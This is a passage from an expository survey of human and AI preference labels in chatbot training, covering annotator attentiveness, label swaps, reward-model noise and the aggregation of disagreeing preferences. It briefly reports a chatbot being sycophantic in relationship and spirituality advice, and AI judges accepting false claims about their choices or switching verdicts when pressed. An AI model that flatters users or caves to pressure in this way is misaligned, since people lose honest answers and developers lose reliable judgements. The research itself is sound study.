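Some of the error in user data comes from people who click at random to get rid of the question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find them. Companies can test paid annotators with questions whose answers they know, but they can't choose what users ask. Cai and Li instead have a stronger model write one of the two answers and a weaker model write the other. A careful user should prefer the stronger model's answer more often, while a careless one will choose each about half the time. In the simplest version,

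P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons. A user with an η of 0.2 will do so in about 27.

The choices alone can't separate η from μ. A share of 60% could come from a fully attentive user (η = 1) when μ is 0.6, or from a very careless one (η = 0.2) when μ is 1. Separating scale from the size of the preferences is a very similar problem. Cai and Li assume that μ is known, and suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it by labelling a few dozen pairs. An algorithm then estimates how attentiveness varies across users and how attentive each one probably is.

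Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who each made 50 choices. Attentive users chose according to a reward model, and careless users chose by a simulated coin toss. They then trained a chatbot on the choices and measured how often its answers beat those of the same chatbot before training.

| Models that wrote the two answers | μ | Trained on all users | Trained on users judged attentive | Trained on users known to be attentive |
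|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Somewhat unequal | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Same model | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when one model was better than the other, but had no effect when the same model wrote both answers, because careful and careless users then looked the same. The gain ranged from one to six percentage points with other prompts and another mix of users.

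These simulated users differed only in how much attention they paid, but real users also want different things. If someone carefully chooses the weaker model's answers half the time because they are shorter, the method will give them an η of about zero and may discard their choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their requests differ, but people can also want different answers to the same request. A user who reads both answers closely and consistently picks the more flattering one will look very attentive if the stronger model also flatters more. The method could therefore filter out many random choices without preventing another update like the one in April.

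### What readers vote for

A developer might have an AI model predict what users would like, to avoid relying on noisy clicks. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, tested whether AI models can predict which answers attract real votes. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, three websites where people answer each other's questions. Answers to popular questions get more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels.

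They then asked four families of AI models, including GPT and Claude, to write answers aimed at each level. Another AI model scored all the answers for logic (explicit claims and support), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (memorable wording). When the models aimed for more votes, they added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Human answers with more votes tended to have more affect and expression, and slightly less logic.

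A statistical model learned from the AI-written answers which scores go with a high level. Its predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the real one for other AI-written answers, but −0.07 for human answers. In a smaller test, four AI judges tried to pick the most popular of four human answers. They were right between 8% and 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A simple predictor that used the scores for logic, affect and expression was right 44% of the time.

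The AI models don't necessarily have worse taste than the voters. The votes come from readers, most of whom didn't ask the question and won't have to act on the answer. The votes also depend on which answers people saw, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results are associations, not effects of the writing itself. When 100 annotators compared AI-written answers with matching human ones, they preferred the AI's answer in 60% of 134 comparisons, even though they found it less human-like 93% of the time.

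Votes resemble a toll-lane choice even less than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do, because the voter usually didn't need the answer. A chatbot trained on votes would probably become more emotional and more quotable. This might suit someone who wants an entertaining story, but not someone who wants to understand a lab result.

### The case for learning from users

User data also have advantages that paid annotation can't easily match, most obviously scale. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in April 2025, so if one in a thousand rated a response once a week, the company would get 500,000 ratings a week. These users also come from a much broader population than the people who sign up for paid online tasks, though those who rate responses may not be typical users. Busy people avoided Dutch and Swedish travel surveys, and they may also ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

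Another advantage, which Cai and Li stress, is that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. An electrician who asks about an unusual fuse box knows what it looks like and why they asked, while a paid annotator has to guess. Annotators can also reward the wrong things, as PRISM's participants may have done with length, so relying only on paid labels wouldn't remove the problem.

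How much to trust users probably depends on the request. A programmer who runs the suggested code finds out within a minute whether it works, almost like a driver in the express lane. Someone who asks whether to leave their partner may not know for years. Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, fit this pattern. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users can rarely check an answer on these subjects, though they may also push harder for agreement.

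A developer could therefore give approval more weight when users can test the answer, and combine it with expert judgement when they can't. For advice that takes time to prove right or wrong, the developer could ask users weeks later how it turned out. Many wouldn't reply, and some would still be grateful for bad advice, but those who replied would have had time to experience the result.

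## Experiments that swap or repeat preference labels

Most preference datasets record an annotator's answer about a given pair of responses only once. A single label doesn't show whether the annotator would choose the same response the next day, or with the two responses in the other order. Two papers from 2026 study how stable labels are. One secretly swapped people's choices, and the other compared answers that the same person gave to identical or very similar questions.

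### Swapping the response people chose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In the original experiment, people chose between faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants the selected response alone on a new page and asked why it was better. In four of the 20 cases, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice.

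Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This is weaker evidence against preference labels than it seems. Wu made the swap after the choice, so the label a developer would have recorded was still correct. Participants also couldn't see both responses while they wrote, and some may have noticed the swap but not objected. In 35% of cases, the explanation fitted the response they had chosen, even though they didn't mention a swap. Only 21% of explanations fitted the substitute, and most of the rest were too vague to fit either.

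The experiment is better evidence against using written explanations to check labels. When annotators didn't notice a swap, their explanations were as long as those for unswapped labels and took as long to write, so a fluent explanation doesn't show that the annotator chose for that reason.

Wu also found that participants' choices matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56% of the time, while random choices would have matched 50%. This result is more worrying for the labels themselves, though some of the mismatch may be real disagreement between people rather than error.

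### Telling AI judges that they chose the other response

Developers often use language models instead of human annotators to judge responses. Wu tested 15 of these judges on 200 pairs of responses each. After a judge had picked a response and explained why, Wu calmly referred to the other response as its choice and asked for more detail. Nine judges accepted the swap at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time.

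The judges could reread their own explanations, which made the error easier to spot. When Wu first asked for a choice without an explanation, four of the 15 judges accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

Most judges switched their choice when pressed. Wu correctly stated which response each judge had chosen, but called the other one much better and asked the judge to reconsider. The median switching rate was 91% among the 13 judges that Wu tested properly in this way. The judges included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the best current models, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

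### How many wrong labels a reward model absorbs

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of the pairs. Each model then scored 8,552 other pairs whose labels Wu had left unchanged. These are the results for the smaller of the two models.

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Test pairs whose ranking changed |
|---|---|---|
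| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Most of the changes don't show up in it because new errors and new correct answers largely cancel out. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model got about 6% of pairs newly wrong and 5% newly right.

The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster than accuracy. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain the difference. If annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, the score gap is 2.2. Swapping a fifth of the labels leaves A with

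0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

and a score gap of about 1.0. A still wins, so a check on rankings finds nothing wrong. But the gap is less than half as large, which has about the same effect on chatbot training as doubling the penalty λ.

With half of the labels swapped, the data contain no information about what people prefer. The smaller model still ranked responses partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. When Wu used it to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the scores it gave its picks rose with the number of candidates, but the picks were no better than random ones.

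Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. Real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But an annotator who guesses on close pairs gets about half of them right, while Wu reversed every label, so this test exaggerates the harm.

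### Asking the same person twice

Asking the annotator again is a more direct test of a label. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

If the two answers are independent, 68% is what we would expect from people who choose their usual favourite 80% of the time:

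0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Annotators can be more consistent than this when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. But similarity may be easier to judge than which response is better.

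Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked whether some labels express any preference, and looked for repeated questions in existing data. Survey researchers have asked the same thing about political opinions since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to some questions hardly correlated with the answers they gave months later. He concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway, giving what researchers call "non-attitudes".

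Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person rated the same model's identical answers to the same message at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

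The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The greeting's different scores may have a simpler explanation. PRISM's participants rated several answers at once, so someone who used the slider to rank them could give the same greeting 10 next to better answers and 100 next to worse ones. After the first message, both answers came from the same model, so two identical ones could have appeared side by side. Some people may then have moved the sliders apart because the task seemed to require it.

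### Why the harm labels flipped

For *PluriHarms*, a dataset about harmful requests to AI systems, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of these prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points.

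They measured inconsistency by sorting the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculating

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance of the same person's ratings in random groups of prompts

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. When they split the annotators at the median ratio, the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

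The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equally large, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half that gap, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure also seems to combine two results. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict on whether a prompt scored above 50. Removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and removing the more consistent half changed it on 11. Together, these make 28 prompts, or about 18.7%.

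Even 11% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary requests. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, and wrote 64% of them to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a shift of a few points can easily move such prompts across the cutoff of 50.

A larger problem is that the ratio may not measure inconsistency. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator should rate them differently. In this invented example, both annotators are perfectly consistent.

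| Prompt | Annotator who judges the topic | Annotator who judges the request |
|---|---|---|
| Safe question about children | 90 | 10 |
| Dangerous request about children | 90 | 90 |
| Safe question about money | 10 | 10 |
| Dangerous request about money | 10 | 90 |

The annotator who judges the topic gives identical ratings within each theme and so has a ratio of zero, while the one who judges the request has a ratio above 1 and looks erratic. This could also explain why the "consistent" half gave higher ratings, since someone who treats every question on a grave subject as dangerous will have both a low ratio and a high average. The results show that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but not that the more lenient annotators lacked real opinions.

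### Three causes of a 75/25 split

Suppose an annotator repeatedly compares two answers to the question "How do I boil an egg?" Answer A is short, and B explains every step. The annotator chooses A 75% of the time. At least three causes would produce this split.

- **Random error.** The annotator prefers A but is distracted half the time and then clicks at random. This gives A 50% + 25% = 75%.
- **A preference that depends on context.** The annotator prefers A for an experienced cook and B for a child. The instructions don't say who is asking, and the annotator imagines a cook three times out of four.
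- **No attitude.** The annotator doesn't care and always clicks the answer on the left, where A appears three times out of four.

A reward model fitted to these labels would give A the same lead of 1.1 in all three cases. Changing one thing at a time would reveal the cause.

| What the researcher does | Random error | Depends on context | No attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts A on the left | 75% choose A | 75% | 100% |
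| Puts A on the right | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Says that a cook is asking | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Says that a child is asking | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Repeats the question exactly | 63% give the same answer | 63% | 100% |

Researchers can't distinguish error from the effects of context by repeating a question exactly, and the annotator who doesn't care looks the most reliable. Researchers who repeat a question should therefore also reverse the order of the answers.

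The right response depends on the cause. More labels will help with random error. If the preference depends on context, the developer should add the context to the question, because a chatbot that always gives the short answer will fail the child. Labels that don't reflect any attitude are worth discarding. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a 75/25 split can be reasonable when it reflects a weak preference, but point out that a standard random utility model can't distinguish that case from the others.

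### Correcting for order and wording

Danish and British travel researchers could estimate how gains and losses distorted people's answers because they had recorded each person's current trip and varied the questions around it. The same approach works for the order of two responses. *DIAL* (2026) adds an order effect, b, to the Bradley–Terry model for AI judges:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score gap + b)))

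When b is positive, the judge favours whichever response comes first. An analyst can separate b from the score gap only if the order varies and is recorded. If A always comes first, the analyst can't tell how much of the judge's preference for A is due to its quality and how much is due to its position.

The order effect can be large. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), AI judges compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. They preferred the human version 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. If we treat these as results for a single typical pair, the log odds are 0.23 and −1.37. Their average, −0.57, is the score gap without the order effect, which corresponds to preferring the human version 36% of the time. Averaging the log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, so the calculation matches the one Danish researchers used to cancel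 out gains and losses.

Other AI judges show little sign of being swayed by the order of responses. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five responses at a time, and each position won 18% to 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order matters most when the responses are close in quality.

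Position also affects people's choices. Wu cites an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

The effect of a question's wording is harder to correct for. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then asked which of two routes they preferred. One route might have earned more points so far while the other made better progress towards the goal, which was worth 50 points. Changing only the question shifted people towards judging by points earned or by progress, though the effect was significant in only some versions. Displaying a statistic next to each route also changed their choices, even though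 nobody told them to use it.

Averaging the results from the two orders gives a natural neutral point. Question wording has no equivalent, so a developer has to decide which question matters and ask it consistently.

### What a label record should contain

An analyst would need to know at least four things about each label to make corrections like those in travel research. PRISM records more of them than most datasets do.

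| Fact about the task | What it could reveal | Does PRISM record it? |
|---|---|---|
| The other responses | Whether people rate an answer relative to its rivals | Yes |
| Order on the screen | A habit of favouring one position | No |
| Earlier items | Tiredness, or contrast with the previous answer | Mostly |
| Wording of the question and instructions | Whether people answered different questions | Yes |

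Kirk and colleagues' documentation for PRISM gives the text of each question and links every rating to a participant, a conversation and a turn. It also gives the time each conversation ended, so an analyst can largely reconstruct what the participant had already seen. But Kirk and colleagues warn that the answers are numbered randomly and that the numbers don't match the order on the screen. If Chen and colleagues used these numbers to control for position in their analysis of PRISM, they can't have removed any real effect of position.

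Researchers also can't measure the effect of a recorded condition that never varies. For example, every PRISM participant saw the same rating question, so the data can't show whether another wording would have changed the scores.

HH-RLHF, which Wu used, records much less. Each entry consists of a chosen and a rejected response, so an analyst can see both options but not who chose between them, where each response appeared, or what the annotator had just read. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated questions, varied wordings or timing data that their tests require.

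### When noise averages out

Errors in preference data often cancel out over many labels, which is the usual defence of such data. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human judgements about where to place advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split them into random halves, and estimated people's overall preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was about 0.97. Wu's reward models also ordered most pairs correctly when 10% of the labels were wrong.

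Averaging needs enough labels, though. If each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the better response, a majority vote of five annotators will choose it 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 will choose it 85% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each response, but many preference datasets have one label per pair. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs.

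More labels don't help when the errors are all in the same direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to differ only in wording.

| What both prompts ask about | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
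| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, many people gave very different ratings to the two prompts, but the differences cancelled out on average. For the reactor, they left a gap of 15 points between the averages. Adding a thousand annotators would probably measure that gap more precisely but not remove it. Splitting the data into halves wouldn't reveal it, because both halves would contain the same wording. The high reliability in *LLMAdBench* suggests that random error is small, but it can't rule out a bias that all the annotators share. *LLMAdBench* did randomise the order of the responses, so a shared habit of choosing the left one wouldn't favour either response.

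Random errors can also shift an average on a scale with fixed ends. If a prompt deserves a 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 and half of the annotators move the slider at random, the average will be about 70, no matter how many people answer.

A more sophisticated defence is to model the noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models that give each annotator a separate reliability, which multiplies the score gap in the logit formula as the scale μ does in travel models. Careless annotators' labels then count for less. But someone whose preferences sensibly depend on context would also get a low reliability, and to handle someone who always clicks on the left, the model needs a term for order effects instead.

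Collecting the data to tell these people apart need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For a dataset of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the original $5,000. They also recommend letting annotators say that they are unsure, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting labels in this way produces better reward models.

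## One reward model fitted to people who disagree

Developers usually train one reward model on labels from many people. The standard formula treats all disagreement between these people as noise. Repeated labels show that some of it is noise, but people also want different things. A single score then has to combine their preferences, and the standard method doesn't average them.

### A weak majority and a strong minority

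Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B by 5 units. On average, people prefer B by 0.8 units:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

Each person chooses according to the logit formula. People in the majority choose A 73.1% of the time, and people in the minority choose it 0.7% of the time. The share of comparisons that A wins is

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.7% = 51.4%

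A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gives A a lead of about 0.06, even though B has the higher average utility.

The minority's strong preference has little effect because the logistic curve flattens. Someone who prefers B by 1 unit chooses it 73% of the time. Strengthening that preference by another 4 units adds only 26 percentage points, because the probability of choosing B can't exceed 100%. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the model will still score A higher however strong the minority's preference becomes. If the 30% prefer B by 100 units, the average favours B by 29.3 units, but A still wins 51% of comparisons.

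They also consider many pairs of responses, with a reward that is a weighted sum of text features. If the differences in features follow a bell curve, the fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's influence on that average depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the person's probability of choosing the first response. This is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and 0.007 for someone who is 99.3% certain.

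In Aouad and colleagues' formula, doubling a person's preferences when they are already very strong roughly halves that person's weight. The person's total influence therefore levels off but doesn't disappear, so the formula doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the model ends up ignoring the people who care most.

### Comparing utilities between people

B is better on average only if a unit of utility means the same for everyone. Someone who chooses B 99.3% of the time may care a lot about it or may just answer very carefully. If the minority prefers B by only 1 unit and has a scale of 5, its choices stay the same, but the average favours A by 0.4 units.

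Travel researchers can express everyone's preferences in money, even though a pound matters more to some people than to others. Preference labels have no common unit, so researchers who want to average them usually assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain why comparability matters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy certain basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers traced this result to the assumption that utilities can't be compared between people, and averaging becomes possible once that assumption is dropped.

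Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a technical reason to average people's scores. Adding 10 to all of one person's scores changes none of that person's choices. But it may change who counts as worst off, so a rule that maximises the score of the worst-off person would depend on an arbitrary number. A weighted average avoids this problem because the extra 10 raises every response's average by the same amount. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid it. They consider how much weight each person should get a question of policy. The argument also assumes that the scale of each person's scores is already settled, since multiplying one person's scores by 10 can change how the average ranks the responses.

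### Ranking by average win rate

The pooled model ranks responses much as a Borda count ranks candidates. In a Borda count, a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. A chatbot response's equivalent of a Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another response drawn at random from the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that the standard reward model ranks responses by this probability. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation does too.

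Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give the exact relationship for data that compare every pair of responses equally often:

actual average win rate = predicted average win rate + penalty × score

The penalty is a small term that stops scores from growing without limit. Apart from the penalty's effect, the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate.

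A response that few people love can do well under this rule. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal-sized groups of readers and summaries of three different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for readers who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for readers who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for readers who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
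| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins most often, although its average utility is clearly lower than that of the short and long summaries. The win rates are so close that a chatbot trained on the resulting scores would barely distinguish between the three lengths.

The ranking also depends on which responses are in the dataset, because a response's average win rate depends on its opponents. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also tested 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, using utilities estimated from people's answers. Changing the mix of options could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. This dependence on the mix remains even with unlimited data.

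Near-duplicates can distort the ranking for the same reason. If a dataset contains ten versions of one answer, the other answers are mostly compared with that one. Procaccia and colleagues therefore give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In their test, which used one prompt and language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates affected the standard reward model much more than theirs.

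Borda-type scoring limits each person's influence, which may appeal to a developer who doubts that utilities are comparable across people. But it's hard to defend a ranking of two responses that can change when somebody adds a third that nobody intends to use.

### What pairs can't reveal

In the 70/30 example, the developer sees only that A wins 51.4% of comparisons. If everyone preferred A by 0.06 units, the data would look the same. With one label per person, no number of labels on this pair can distinguish the two populations.

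Procaccia and colleagues prove more generally that for any method of fitting rewards, however much data it has, there are two annotators whose average reward it gets wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Stronger assumptions can help. Procaccia and colleagues mention earlier positive results that require enough different responses, and travel researchers make progress by assuming that people differ only in how they weigh a few measured attributes.

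Pairwise comparisons also don't show which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose X and Y are similar short answers and Z is a detailed one. Half of readers prefer short answers, half prefer detailed ones, and nobody cares about the difference between X and Y. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if people's opinions of the three answers were unrelated. Asking people to choose the best of all three would distinguish the two cases.

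| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same readers like X and Y | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Opinions of the three are unrelated | 33% | 33% | 33% |

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a probit model with correlated utilities, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise win rates, but adding choices of the best of three identifies the correlations. The result about pairs applies when the data don't show which answers came from the same person. If a dataset records who gave each label, the developer can see whether people who choose X over Z tend to choose Y over Z.

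The gain was modest on real data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used rankings and ratings of sushi, jokes and films, not AI text. Given a person's ranking of four items, their model predicted which of two others the person would prefer. On the dataset in which everyone ranked the same kinds of sushi, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a standard logit. On jokes and most of the film data, the two models did equally well.

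Correlations matter more when a developer wants to offer a choice. Under the logit, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was two cuts of tuna, which the same people tend to like. Under the correlated model, it was tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people then had a favourite on the menu. An app that shows two answers to every request might also do better if the answers appeal to different people.

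### When a third response changes the scores

Asking people to choose the best of three options causes problems if the developer keeps the standard model. The multinomial logit, which extends the binary logit to several options, assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options stays the same whatever else is available.

Travel researchers call the resulting error the red bus/blue bus problem, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues trace to a 1960 review by the economist Gérard Debreu. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, adding an identical blue bus shouldn't lead anyone to stop driving, but the logit predicts that a third of commuters will use each option.

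*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) makes the same point about text. Suppose a chatbot has to guess someone's favourite pet, and people are equally likely to prefer "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" should take choices away from "cat", not from "dog". Text is especially prone to this problem because there are many ways to say the same thing.

Xu and colleagues then trained a reward model on choices between answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. When each training comparison included one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. When each included one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell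 below 50%.

The reversal happened because GPT-4's wins were split among three answers. Together, those answers still won about 70% of the time, but each won only about 23%. The single GPT-3.5 answer won about 30%, so the reward model scored it higher. The experiment shows how the standard model fails when answers are similar, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen with human annotators.

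Developers may already have suitable data. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) note that the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, collected rankings of several responses and then split them into pairs. Tang and Feng instead train chatbots directly on the best response or the top few. Their versions beat competing methods on two standard tests, and one based on rankings rather than utilities did especially well. Their multinomial logit version still has the red bus/blue bus problem.

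### Counting wrong rankings

The usual training method penalises a reward model more heavily the more confidently it contradicts a label. Aouad and colleagues propose a simple change, the sign estimator, which only counts how many labels the model contradicts. In practice, it minimises a smooth approximation of this count, because minimising the count directly takes too much computation.

The method relies on symmetry, meaning that for everyone who likes a response 2 units more than average, someone else likes it 2 units less. If so, response A wins more than half of its comparisons with response B exactly when A's average utility is higher. A mixed logit meets this condition with bell-shaped distributions, but not with the skewed distributions that travel researchers use for the value of time.

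The 70/30 population isn't symmetric either. Since A wins 51.4% of comparisons, the sign estimator would also score A higher. Even when symmetry holds, the method recovers only the order of the average utilities, not the size of the gaps. It also needs a lot of data. The guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for most statistical estimates.

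Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played each one, guided by a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and judged 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The standard reward model differed from the average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. The researchers didn't make the simulated preferences symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But simulated people may differ from each other less than real people do, or in different ways.

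### Response times as a measure of strength

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model. While someone compares two options, evidence builds up at a rate v, the utility difference between them, with random fluctuations. The person chooses A when the total reaches b, or B when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is then

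P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2b × v))

This is the binary logit with a scale of 2b. The boundary b represents caution, since a cautious person waits for more evidence and makes fewer mistakes. Choices reveal only b multiplied by v, but response times make it possible to separate them. For people with the same preference,

v = b × average choice / average response time

where a choice counts as 1 for A and −1 for B. In the 70/30 example with b = 0.5, the minority would decide in about 43% of the time that the majority takes.

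Echenique and colleagues use this to estimate the average utility difference from one choice per anonymous person. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, then average the products. With b = 0.5, a choice that takes 0.1 units of time counts about ten times as much as one that takes 0.25. Their method estimates b from the fastest responses. In theory, it would correctly find that B has the higher average utility in the 70/30 example.

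However, the method requires everyone to have the same b, which is another way of assuming that utilities are comparable. If some people are less cautious, the method can wrongly treat their speed as a sign of strong feelings. When labeling AI text, an annotator may take a minute to read two answers and a second to choose, so most of the recorded time is unrelated to preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time that isn't part of the decision. Annotators who click at random to finish quickly are another problem, because the method gives them a lot of weight.

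The human evidence comes from simpler choices. In one dataset, 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum today and $10 later. The researchers fitted each person's preferences separately, then tried to recover the average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, their estimate of how people weigh money against delay, which used response times, was about 4° from that average, compared with about 6° or 7° for a standard model without response times. The standard model was already close, so these data left little room for improvement.

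### What two labels from the same person add

Shirali and colleagues propose linking labels from the same annotator. Like several answers from one traveller, linked labels can show that people differ. If each person in the 70/30 population compares A and B twice, with independent noise, 37% choose A both times, compared with 26% if everyone had the same weak preference for A. Annotators don't have to repeat the same pair, because a model can learn the pattern from linked labels on different pairs. Shirali and colleagues use the estimated variation to correct the formula for direct preference optimisation.

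Two labels from each person still don't show who feels more strongly. In another population, half of people prefer A by 1.7 units and the other half prefer B by 1.5. As in the 70/30 population, A wins 51.4% of comparisons and people choose it twice in 37% of cases. But the average preference here favours A by 0.1 units, whereas in the 70/30 population it favours B by 0.8. A third label from each person would help to distinguish the two populations.

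If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, and every group labels every pair, there is an exact solution that uses only unanimous verdicts. Suppose ten people represent the 70/30 population. The odds that all ten choose A rather than all choosing B are

exp(7 × 1 − 3 × 5) = exp(−8)

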